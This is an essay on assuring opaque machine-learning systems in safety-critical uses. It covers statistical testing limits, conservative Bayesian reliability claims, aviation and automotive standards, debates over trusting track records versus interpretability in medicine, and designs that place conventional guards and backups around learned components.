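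When both errors are costly, a test must establish an upper limit on the rate of each, and the rarer kind of case determines how large the test must be. If 1% of people have a disease, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 sick people. A model that catches all 100 might still miss up to 3% of sick people in use. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, the developers would need 3,000 sick people and no misses, or about 300,000 people in a random sample. They would need a smaller sample if they deliberately collected sick patients, but they would then have to show that these patients resemble the ones the clinic will see. Hospitals tend to have the most scans of advanced tumours, which are also the easiest to find, so a test on those scans could underestimate how often the model misses tumours in the clinic.

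Testing can still meet modest targets after a few errors. By the standard formula, one error raises the requirement from 3,000 cases to about 4,700, and five errors raise it to about 10,500. Bloomfield and Rushby say the number of tests becomes astronomical once there are any failures, which is too pessimistic for these targets.

### Adding prior confidence

Instead of testing for 115,000 years, aircraft makers start with reasons for thinking that the software has few faults or none, and use testing to add to that confidence. Combining the two rigorously is hard because an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few experts could supply these honestly. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) points out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and quickly learn the results,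 as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts on critical software see few products and seldom learn their true failure rates.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In its simplest form, the assessor states only P, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults at all. The method then assumes whatever would make the final prediction worst. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate, q. After n clean trials, the chance of m more clean trials is then

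[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

If q were large, the clean trials would almost have ruled it out. If q were tiny, it would do little harm. The worst value lies in between, and a computer can find it. For large n, the formula gives these minimum chances:

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Chance of n more clean trials | Chance of 10n more clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
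| 10% | at least 48% | at least 16% |
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 90% | at least 97% | at least 93% |
| 93% | at least 98% | at least 95% |

The figure in the top row is worse than Littlewood and Strigini's one half because the method no longer treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing. An assessor who cannot rule out any failure rate has to allow for the possibility that the system was always likely to fail soon and has avoided failure by luck.

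Bloomfield and Rushby use this method to conclude that n clean hours make another 10n likely, given justified prior confidence. The bottom row shows that to be 95% sure of 10n more clean hours, the assessor must already be 93% sure that the system has no faults. A system without faults never fails, so the assessor was at least 93% sure of those hours before the test began, and the test added at most two percentage points. Testing adds more confidence when the period being predicted is shorter. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), 82% prior confidence is enough to be 95% sure of another n clean hours.

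A weak prior can even make the test longer. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how far a driverless car must go without a death to show that it is as safe as the average American driver. The simple formula gives 275 million miles. The conservative method requires only 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than the average driver, but 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident.

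### Bootstrapping

Only a few copies of a new aircraft type fly in its first year, so it needs far fewer than a billion safe hours that year. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest it might need about 100,000, which 10,000 hours of clean testing would support by the tenfold rule. In what engineers call bootstrapping, a clean first year then supports a larger second year, and so on.

The faster the fleet grows, the shorter the period that a clean record can support. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if the rule gives a factor of ten and the fleet stays the same size, one clean year supports the next ten. If the manufacturer adds vehicles at a steady rate, that year supports only about the next 2.3 years, because the fleet drives more each year.

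Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of driverless cars, objects that bootstrapping exposes the first users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider bootstrapping ethical as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage. Their defence depends on the prior confidence, without which the first year of operation is an experiment on anyone nearby. Koopman also rejects bootstrapping that relies only on testing and accumulated experience.

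If confidence rests on the system having no faults, a single failure can undo the whole process by proving that a fault exists. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses a version of the method that allows for some failures, and applies it to a monitor that decides whether to override a driverless car. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. The paper examines how many failure-free decisions it takes to restore 95% confidence after one failure.

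In one of their cases, an assessor who records the two kinds of error separately needs about 10 trillion clean decisions. An assessor who records only that "a failure" occurred calculates that about a thousandth as many are enough, and so trusts the monitor far too soon. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of clean decisions is enough, because the assessor can't rule out that an acceptable monitor would never make the kind of error this one has just made. When both kinds of error are costly, assessors should therefore count them separately, even if the safety target is for the total.

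### Whether opacity removes the prior

For conventional software, the prior confidence comes from a chain of checks. Engineers write down what the system must do to be safe. They then show that the specification meets those requirements, that the program implements the specification, and that anything else in the program is harmless. Another engineer can examine the reasons behind each step.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that learned models break this chain. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model does well on its examples, and developers hope it will do well on similar ones. No engineer can say why a particular number has its value, or show that the whole set behaves safely in every case. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this falls well short of the understanding that assurance requires.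 Researchers can also prove that small changes to an input won't change the output, but only for fairly simple networks, not for a car's object detector. Even then, the proof wouldn't show that the output is correct, since a detector can misidentify a pedestrian in the same way each time.

The usual chain doesn't work for these models, but opacity is only part of the reason. The three-rule list for predicting rearrest is completely readable, and an engineer could quickly prove that a program applies it correctly. Its predictions would still often be wrong, because three facts about a person don't determine whether the police will arrest them. To be confident that the error rate is very low, people need to know that the calculation gives the right answer, and reading it isn't enough. A readable tumour detector would face much the same problem, because nobody can write a complete specification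 of what a tumour looks like. Rudin's interpretable models help people find faults, but they don't by themselves provide the 93%.

Conventional software may not deserve such confidence either. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate these extreme rates for any complex software. A bridge builder can design for twice the expected load, but software has no comparable margin because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than from too much stress. A development method's good record helps only a little. If the method succeeded in all of its first ten projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, its chance of succeeding in the eleventh is 11/12, or about 92%.

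Small doubts about a certificate matter a great deal. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner types really do have at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% are much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing else about a new type should then assume a risk of

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

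Suppose a certificate puts the risk of failure at one in ten million, but a passenger can believe only that it is one in a thousand, because even thorough assessments are sometimes wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of such errors.

So the contrast between understood software and opaque models is not sharp enough to support the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that commercial aviation has an excellent safety record, and that airlines and regulators investigate every incident and correct the problems they find. This is a good reply, but it relies partly on experience after certification, which a learned system could also accumulate.

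An assessor can have some grounds for confidence in an opaque system. Bishop and colleagues accept that a complex driverless car is very unlikely to be free of faults, but an assessor might still have some confidence that its accident rate is below a low bound. In their example, simulations, track tests and results from similar systems make a decision maker 80% confident that the car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. For a small test fleet with no accidents so far, that is enough to be 90% confident of three times as much accident-free driving as the fleet has already done. This approximation holds only for about the first 100 vehicle-months. The 80% is also a judgement not backed by a chain of checks, and two honest assessors might choose 80% and 40%. Opacity makes this prior confidence weaker and harder to defend, which rules out a claim of 10⁻⁹ but not every claim.

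### What regulators and standards bodies accept

Bishop and colleagues explain that, for design faults, Western aviation regulators accept evidence that developers followed the good practice set out in a guideline called DO-178C. The regulators don't ask software makers to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ statistically. Littlewood and Strigini had objected that an earlier edition set a target, stated that nobody could prove it had been met, and then allowed something weaker. British nuclear regulators ask for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing. They have usually applied this approach to systems that don't individually need such low failure rates, because each is only one of several layers of protection in the plant. Guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite told assessors never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

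DO-178C is a standard for conventional software, which engineers can trace back to its requirements. Developers can document how they trained a network, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby, they can't fully trace the network back to its requirements. For unmanned aircraft, the industry guideline F3269-17 endorses using conventional software to monitor the learned component and take over if it leaves safe limits. The regulator's confidence then rests on the conventional software.

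Carmakers have standards that deal with AI directly, and Salako and Muhammad list four that apply in 2026. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as a sensor that can't see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both to AI components. ANSI/UL 4600 sets out how to examine the evidence for an autonomous product's safety. These standards help a manufacturer organise the case for a learned component, but they don't shorten the testing. A carmaker claiming a death rate as low as a human driver's would still need evidence for it.

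### Tasks that testing can reach

The best reply to the engineers is that many decisions don't need such low failure rates. People make many costly decisions today with error rates of several percent, so a machine could fail a thousand times more often than an aircraft's flight controls are allowed to and still make fewer errors than people do. Littlewood and Strigini made this point themselves in 1993. They noted that human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk, partly by operating where a surgeon can't.

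The 3/n formula shows which claims a test could support.

| Claim | Highest acceptable rate | Error-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A tumour detector matches a reader who misses 5% | 5 × 10⁻² per tumour | about 60 tumours |
| A model errs on at most one case in 1,000 | 10⁻³ per case | 3,000 cases |
| Nuclear safety software reaches the limit in the British guidelines | 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
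| A car causes no more deaths than the average US driver | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft system meets the catastrophic-failure target | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| A processor controlling urban trains meets its target | 10⁻¹² per hour | 3 trillion hours |

A large hospital group could run the first two tests, and engineers could run the third on a simulator. The tumour detector could miss four tumours and still pass if the test included about 180. No one could complete the last three tests before the system goes into use. The engineers' argument is therefore strong for flight controls and weak for a model that reads scans, even though errors in both can do serious harm.

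How often the system decides complicates this division. A car's obstacle detector that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of one in 1,000 means 36 errors an hour. Most would be harmless because the next image corrects them, but a test on individual images can't show that the harmful ones are rare enough. At the same error rate, a turbine inspector who examines a few dozen blades a day would make an error every few weeks. Another complication is that people may hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although the country has about 3,200 road deaths a year. Showing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers takes 100 times as many test miles as showing that it is equally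 safe.

When it is feasible to test enough cases, the difficulty is making the test valid. The cases must be drawn at random from real use rather than chosen for convenience, since testing a car only in summer shows little about how it performs in winter. A single average can also hide a dangerous situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that one overall failure rate is rarely adequate for learned components, because a camera system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than on a clear day. They split the conditions of use into separate situations and keep a count for each. Applying this method to a detector for pedestrians and other road users exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single rate had concealed. But splitting the data requires more testing. An assessor who wants the same bound in each of eight situations needs 3,000 clean cases for each, or 24,000 in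 total.

Someone also has to judge correctly whether each answer was right. If experts mislabel one scan in 200, they can't use those labels to show that a model errs on fewer than one in 1,000. False alarms are especially hard to judge when the system acts on them. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and their verdict is only as good as the simulation. Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Testing is then limited by whether anyone can trust the simulator and the program that marks the answers.

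The formulas also assume that trials are independent, but neighbouring decisions usually aren't. A car on an empty motorway, for example, may make thousands of easy decisions in a row. If failures come in clusters, a long clean run may mean only that the system has been in an easy stretch. Salako and Muhammad show that if an assessor allows for this possibility, very long clean runs can eventually reduce confidence in the system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that more clean tests never reduce confidence in systems simple enough to have no faults at all, such as some reactor protection systems, but few people would put a large neural network in that category.

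Finally, the system and its surroundings have to stay the same. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. The car needs about 19 million more miles without a death there if the assessor is 99% sure that the new city is no more dangerous, and about 170 million, more than twice what the first city required, if the assessor is 80% sure. In a smaller example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), the assessor is 90% sure that the new setting is no harder and has already seen 200 clean runs in it. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old setting raises confidence only from 84% to 90%.

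The same calculation applies to each new version of the software. If a hospital retrained its tumour detector every month and wanted to show each time that it missed fewer than one tumour in 1,000, it would need either another 3,000 tumours that the developers had never used or a good reason to think that the new version was no worse.

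## The case for accepting a proven track record

Testing can be enough to justify using an opaque system for many decisions with lower stakes than controlling an aircraft. A hospital may have good evidence that a model reads scans accurately without knowing how. Alex London argued in 2019 that such evidence should usually be enough in medicine, and that people who also demand an explanation hold machines to a higher standard than drugs or doctors.

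### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) disagree with London's conclusion in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, but they collect other writers' similar examples, including penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy.

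Treatments based on plausible theories have hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting it to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more people were getting cancer, and more were dying, than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though someone had a reason to expect each of them to work.

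London says engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors know far fewer of the causes of disease, so London thinks careful testing is a better guide for them than explanation. Doctors' own judgement is also opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often can't say which facts mattered, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, also says in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* that people can read a handwritten number without being able to explain how they did it.

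London concludes that choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk unless another benefit makes up for it, and that without assurance of such a benefit "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". By this standard, the hospital that chose the readable intensive-care model, which gave about four fewer warnings per hundred deaths, would need to identify that benefit.

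These examples show that a plausible explanation is a poor reason to adopt an untested treatment, but background knowledge can still warn us about a tested one. The pneumonia network would have passed its test, and doctors found the problem because of what they knew about asthma.

The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard, which many models with excellent test scores would not meet. A new drug has to pass trials in which researchers record its effects on patients, including side effects. A model that has only classified stored scans has passed something closer to a laboratory test. London accepts this, so he wants trials before clinical use and limits on what each model may do, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. The trials should compare the model with ordinary care and measure patients' health, and hospitals should keep checking the model afterwards.

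### Hinton's surgeon

Hinton posted a short version of the argument on Twitter in 2020. Suppose you have cancer and must choose between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but has a 90% cure rate, and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. Hinton asked whether you would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Most people would presumably say no, and a ban would be hard to defend if the figures were right. A trial could check them. By the standard formula, one with about 200 patients per surgeon has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

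Hinton's example assumes that the two rates are comparable, which is what people usually disagree about. Suppose the AI operated on 900 patients with early cancer and cured 95% of them, and on 100 with advanced cancer and cured 45%, for an overall rate of 90%. The human surgeon operated on 500 of each and cured 98% of the early cases and 62% of the advanced ones, for an overall rate of 80%. Patients at either stage would have a better chance with the human, whose overall rate is lower only because the human treated more advanced cases.

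A cure rate can also hide needless operations. If half of the AI's patients never had cancer and it cured 80% of the rest, 90 out of every 100 would be free of cancer afterwards. The false positives would make it look better than a human surgeon who operated only on people with cancer and cured 80% of them.

The example also offers only two choices, but the patient might prefer a human surgeon who takes the AI's advice, or a readable system with a cure rate of 89%. In 2016, Hinton said there was no need to train new radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he now says AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them. This is closer to the first alternative, in which a doctor works with AI.

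### Computational reliabilism

In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offered a more general defence of opaque systems, which they called computational reliabilism. It builds on process reliabilism, an older theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a tree outside without knowing any optics. Similarly, Durán and Formanek say that someone can be justified in believing the result of a reliable computation without knowing how it works.

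Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff can be justified in believing a dose is right because the system usually gets doses right, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

To show that a system is reliable, Durán and Formanek look to four kinds of evidence:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
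- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or some arbitrary assumption in it;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on transparency. Suppose that program A classifies skin lesions, and program P displays the features that A supposedly used. A doctor who trusts A because of P's display needs a reason to believe the display is accurate. P may be as hard to follow as A, so the doctor would need another program to explain P, and so on.

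This is a good argument against treating a post-hoc explanation as proof, and Rudin would agree with much of it. But it doesn't apply to the three-rule list for predicting rearrest, because people read the actual calculation and there is no P. Durán and Jongsma also count transparency as evidence for reliability, and at one point call it necessary but not sufficient, which seems to conflict with the claim that trust doesn't require it.

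Reliabilists, too, must eventually trust something without further justification. Test results depend on labels, and someone has to justify trusting the doctors who supplied those labels. But testing has a practical advantage, because outsiders can measure an error rate on new cases without seeing inside the system.

### Why 95% was not enough

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) treats a good score as only part of the evidence. Durán discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result wasn't simply overfitting.

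Durán rejects the network anyway, because nothing in criminology or psychology supports the idea that a face shows whether someone is a criminal. He groups the evidence for reliability into three kinds: technical performance, connection with established science, and scrutiny by the wider community. The network did well only on technical performance.

The network's score of 0.954 is an AUC, which measures how well it ranks criminals above other people. Durán misreads it as meaning that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a network with that AUC would classify about 88% of each group correctly at the threshold where its two error rates are equal. Among 100,000 people of whom 1% were criminals, it would flag about 880 criminals and 11,600 others.

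Durán's second heading is hard to reconcile with London's argument. If a system has to agree with accepted theory, then aspirin would have done badly for most of a century, and a system could get credit for agreeing with a theory like the one behind radical mastectomy. Durán partly deals with this by letting later evidence make up for a lack of theoretical support. His example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched a map of diseases, genes and drugs and suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. A similar system with no biology built in could have made the same suggestion, but Durán says researchers would then have been justified in believing it only after checking it against other knowledge and running clinical trials. London would presumably consider the trials enough.

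### Whether the average covers the case

A success rate describes a group, but a patient wants to know whether the system is right about her. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, give the example of a skilled driver who applies to insure a bright red sports car. Such cars have many accidents, so the insurer charges more. The accident rate may be correct, but the driver is unlike most of the people it describes.

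The usual reply is to divide the cases more finely, by driving record as well as by car. This helps, but every division leaves fewer past cases in each group, and there is always another detail that somebody might think relevant. Human experts who learn from experience have the same difficulty, so the objection applies to all prediction from past cases. It is strongest when a system can't take in a fact that would obviously change the answer.

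Durán replies that reliability is a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, not just the frequency of true results in the past. He accepts that a system, such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, may be reliable in one place and not in another. But his definition makes reliability harder to establish, because someone must decide which range is appropriate and show that the new patient belongs to it.

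An average also counts every mistake equally. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has drawn attention to errors that are very serious but too rare to affect the statistics. A chemotherapy system might get the dose slightly wrong in one case in 100 and prescribe ten times the right dose in one in 10,000. The overdoses would hardly change its accuracy, but a hospital would care far more about them than about the small errors.

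### How reliable is reliable enough

Durán defines a reliable system as one whose outputs are true "most of the time", which taken literally could mean 51%. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that the standard must depend on what happens if a belief based on the output is false.

In an example from philosophy, you go to the bank on a Friday to make a deposit, see a long queue and go home, remembering that the bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit means a small fine, most people would say you know the bank will be open. If it means disaster, they would say you ought to check, although your evidence is the same. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes change what someone knows. The dispute hardly matters in practice, because the costs of errors change how much evidence a person needs before acting, whether or not we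 call the belief knowledge.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. They describe a robot being developed in Germany to help emergency services with hazards such as dirty bombs. It maps radiation, but only from solid objects. A police officer who knows this will be careful in a laboratory where something has spilled. One who doesn't may take a clear map to mean the room is safe, so the same output can lead one officer to a sound belief and the other to a dangerous false negative.

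Most users can't assess such a system themselves, so they need certifiers, meaning institutions that test systems to known standards and are open to public criticism. Schmidt and Blatt say certifiers should receive a description of the main components, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. So even this version of reliabilism requires some knowledge of the inside of the system, though much less than following each decision would.

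This amendment is sensible, but to decide how high the standard should be, an assessor still needs to know the base rate and how much harm false positives and false negatives each cause. Certifiers can also be wrong, so their record deserves the same scrutiny as the machine's.

### Accuracy and benefit to patients

Hatherley and colleagues reverse London's charge of "lethal prejudice." They say it may apply to preferring accurate opaque models over less accurate interpretable ones, because a diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it properly.

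People sometimes reject a good algorithm's advice, particularly after seeing it make a mistake or when they find it opaque. A readable model can therefore do more good than a more accurate opaque one. Suppose that radiologists working alone would miss 100 tumours. An opaque model detects 95 of them, but the radiologists act on only 80% of its correct alarms, so 76 patients benefit. A readable model detects 90, and the radiologists act on 90% of those alarms, so 81 patients benefit.

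These figures are invented. Hatherley and colleagues show that this could happen, and that nobody can tell from accuracy alone, but they don't present a case in which it did. The available evidence is also mixed. In an experiment described in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists who saw explanations followed correct advice more often than those who didn't, but overruled wrong advice less often. Both groups used an opaque model, so a hospital could get these effects without giving up accuracy. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues similarly for keeping the opaque model and adding explanations, even though they are only approximate.

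Hatherley and colleagues add that if enough doctors refuse to use opaque models, designers have a reason to build readable ones, even if the doctors are merely prejudiced. That may be good commercial advice, but prejudice among doctors is equally a reason to train them.

London can accept most of this, since he already asks for trials that measure patients' health, and their results would reflect any reluctance to follow the model. The objection does refute the cruder view that the model with the best test score should be chosen. The track record must cover the model together with the people who use it, and a hospital can't assume that its own staff will respond to the model as another hospital's did.

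### Reasons that people can contest

Even an excellent record may not give people everything they are owed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes between justifying the use of a model and contesting one of its decisions. Experts can justify a model by showing that it performs well across everyone it judges. To contest a decision, a person needs good enough information about her own case to support a demand that it be withdrawn. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions.

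If a bank refuses a woman a loan because its records list another customer's debt as hers, telling her that the model is right 95% of the time won't help. One popular remedy is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the result, such as an income $5,000 higher. But this wouldn't tell her about the debt. Huang and Grote argue that such explanations are poor at revealing errors in the data or the calculation, and suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. She could then ask what would happen if she had no debts. If the answer changed, she would have reason to suspect that the records were wrong.

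Barocas and colleagues describe what can happen when people cannot object to a decision. One automated system decided whether ill people should receive a state-funded carer, and an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years because of flawed software. Neither failure came from machine learning, but both show why people need a way to challenge a system that usually works.

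For the same reason, Barocas and colleagues reject the argument that opaque machines are acceptable because human minds are opaque too. Decisions about jobs, loans and university places usually come from bureaucracies with written rules, several officials and often a right of appeal, rather than from one person's private judgement. Barocas and colleagues quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who says that institutions demand reasons precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to error. On this view, a machine that takes over the decision should be subject to the same safeguards.

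This argument is persuasive for loans and parole, but less so against London, who draws a comparison with a doctor making a diagnosis. Patient and doctor normally both want the right answer, and a patient who doubts the answer can ask for another test. A biopsy is a better way to challenge a reading of a scan than arguing about the radiologist's reasons. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than elsewhere. The argument also doesn't apply to decisions about objects such as turbine blades, which are not owed reasons.

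Patients still have a claim to understand their choices. Durán and Jongsma think doctors can meet it by explaining what a diagnosis means and what the treatments involve, just as they take responsibility for MRI scanners whose workings they don't fully understand. They say a system that offers only one treatment threatens a patient's freedom to choose, even if everyone can read its code. Relying on the doctor's explanation works as long as the doctor can depart from the system's advice. If the system decides alone, the patient needs some other way to challenge the decision.

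### A record of both errors

When both errors are costly, the reliabilist's rule makes sense only if we also treat an alarm and an all-clear as two different processes and ask how often each leads to a true belief. The screening system with 95% sensitivity and specificity counts as reliable by Durán's definition, but at a base rate of 1%, only 16% of its alarms are correct, while more than 99.9% of its all-clears are.

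A single accuracy figure isn't enough to answer that question. In the table, system A is the 95/95 system. System B detects only 20% of sick people but raises slightly fewer false alarms.

| System and base rate, for 10,000 cases | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1% sick | 5 | 495 | 95% |
| B, 1% sick | 80 | 420 | 95% |
| A, 10% sick | 50 | 450 | 95% |
| B, 10% sick | 800 | 382 | 88% |

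At a base rate of 1%, the two systems make the same number of errors, so a hospital would have no reason to prefer either if a miss and a false alarm cost the same. But if a miss costs £100,000 and a false alarm £10,000, system B's errors cost £12.2 million and system A's £5.45 million. If a clinic with a base rate of 10% buys system B because of its 95% accuracy, it will miss 800 of its 1,000 sick patients. A buyer who knows both error rates can work all this out beforehand.

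Collecting those rates takes deliberate effort, because ordinary use tends to reveal one kind of error and hide the other. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can rely on opaque methods to reconstruct images of black holes, but only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. In cancer screening, a biopsy provides such a check when the system raises an alarm, but a tumour missed in a patient who was cleared may not come to light for years. With a car's automatic brakes, needless stops are usually harder to spot than misses. To record its misses, a hospital has to follow up the patients it cleared, or at least a random sample of them. To record needless stops, a carmaker has to review the times its cars braked and nothing happened.

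Even a complete record doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts which premature babies will develop late-onset sepsis, an infection that can kill them. When it reports a raised risk, some doctors give antibiotics at once, and others wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups may trust the algorithm completely, and both say they are putting safety first. They differ over how much harm from unnecessary antibiotics they would accept to prevent one untreated infection.

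## The case for opaque models with guards and abstention

Engineers who can't justify trusting a model may still be able to justify trusting a system that contains it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing can't show an opaque model to be safe enough for an aircraft, but they don't want to ban such models. They would let a learned system steer a car or drone and add other components that stop its failures from causing accidents. Where no such component can determine what is safe, the model can abstain in doubtful cases.

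### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. It assumes that the learned component will sometimes fail, and the safety argument does not depend on the component behaving well. Engineers already treat commercial software of uncertain origin in much the same way. Under the rival trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the component itself good enough through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions, and then rely on it in the safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that people who take this approach often don't assess how much harm a failure could do or how much confidence they need. They accept that most real systems will combine the two perspectives.

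Guards are attractive partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a learned controller tries to fly a drone out of its permitted airspace on one flight in 1,000, and engineers are 99.9% sure that the guard has no faults. A guard without faults stops every attempt, so the chance that the drone escapes on a given flight is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The two figures can be multiplied because whether the guard has a fault doesn't depend on which flights the controller gets wrong. Nobody has to understand the controller, and testers could support the figure of one in 1,000 with 3,000 flights in which it never tries to leave the airspace. But the guard has to be simple enough for engineers to be 99.9% sure that it has no faults.

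### Four designs

A self-driving car's perception system turns sensor data into a picture of the road and everyone on it, and its action system uses that picture to decide what to do. Both may be learned. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways of arranging these parts, and four of them show the main difficulties.

Without a guard, the car's safety depends entirely on the learned parts. This might be acceptable for a task with a safety target modest enough to confirm by testing, but not for driving.

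A simple backup is a separate, conventional system that can override the learned parts. It works well for the drone, because conventional navigation can measure the drone's position and conventional guidance can turn it back. Sometimes designers can change the task to make such a backup possible. A driverless shuttle with its own fenced track, for example, doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

On ordinary roads, the obvious backup is a radar that brakes when something is in the way, but it covers only some of the dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also report tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions and none against sideways collisions at junctions. A defender of simple backups can fairly reply that there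 are many ways to get into trouble but only a few ways to respond in the last second, mainly braking and swerving. Someone would still have to show that the backup always chooses the right one.

In another design, a guard checks each planned action against explicit rules, such as safe braking distances, but relies on the main system's perception of the road. Engineers can verify the rules but not what the main system perceives, and if it fails to detect a pedestrian, the guard won't account for her either. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several published proposals, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping a car out of dangerous situations.

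Their more ambitious design combines the output of two differently built perception systems into a single picture. A guard checks actions against that picture, and a conventional system serves as a backup. The design is modeled on a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. The shutdown system provides the assurance of safety. The other two systems make shutdowns rare, which matters because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive.

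### Why the backup raises false alarms

A backup has to be simple for anyone to be sure of it, and a simple detector can't tell harmless objects from dangerous ones. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a car's main system correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup detects only an obstruction and slams on the brakes.

When dangerous mistakes are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of a backup's interventions. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous mistake in 10 of every million situations, and its backup catches 99% of those mistakes but brakes needlessly in one safe situation in 1,000. Over a million situations, the backup will catch about 10 mistakes and brake needlessly about 1,000 times, so about 99% of its interventions will be false alarms. Improving the main system raises that share further, because fewer real mistakes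 are left to catch.

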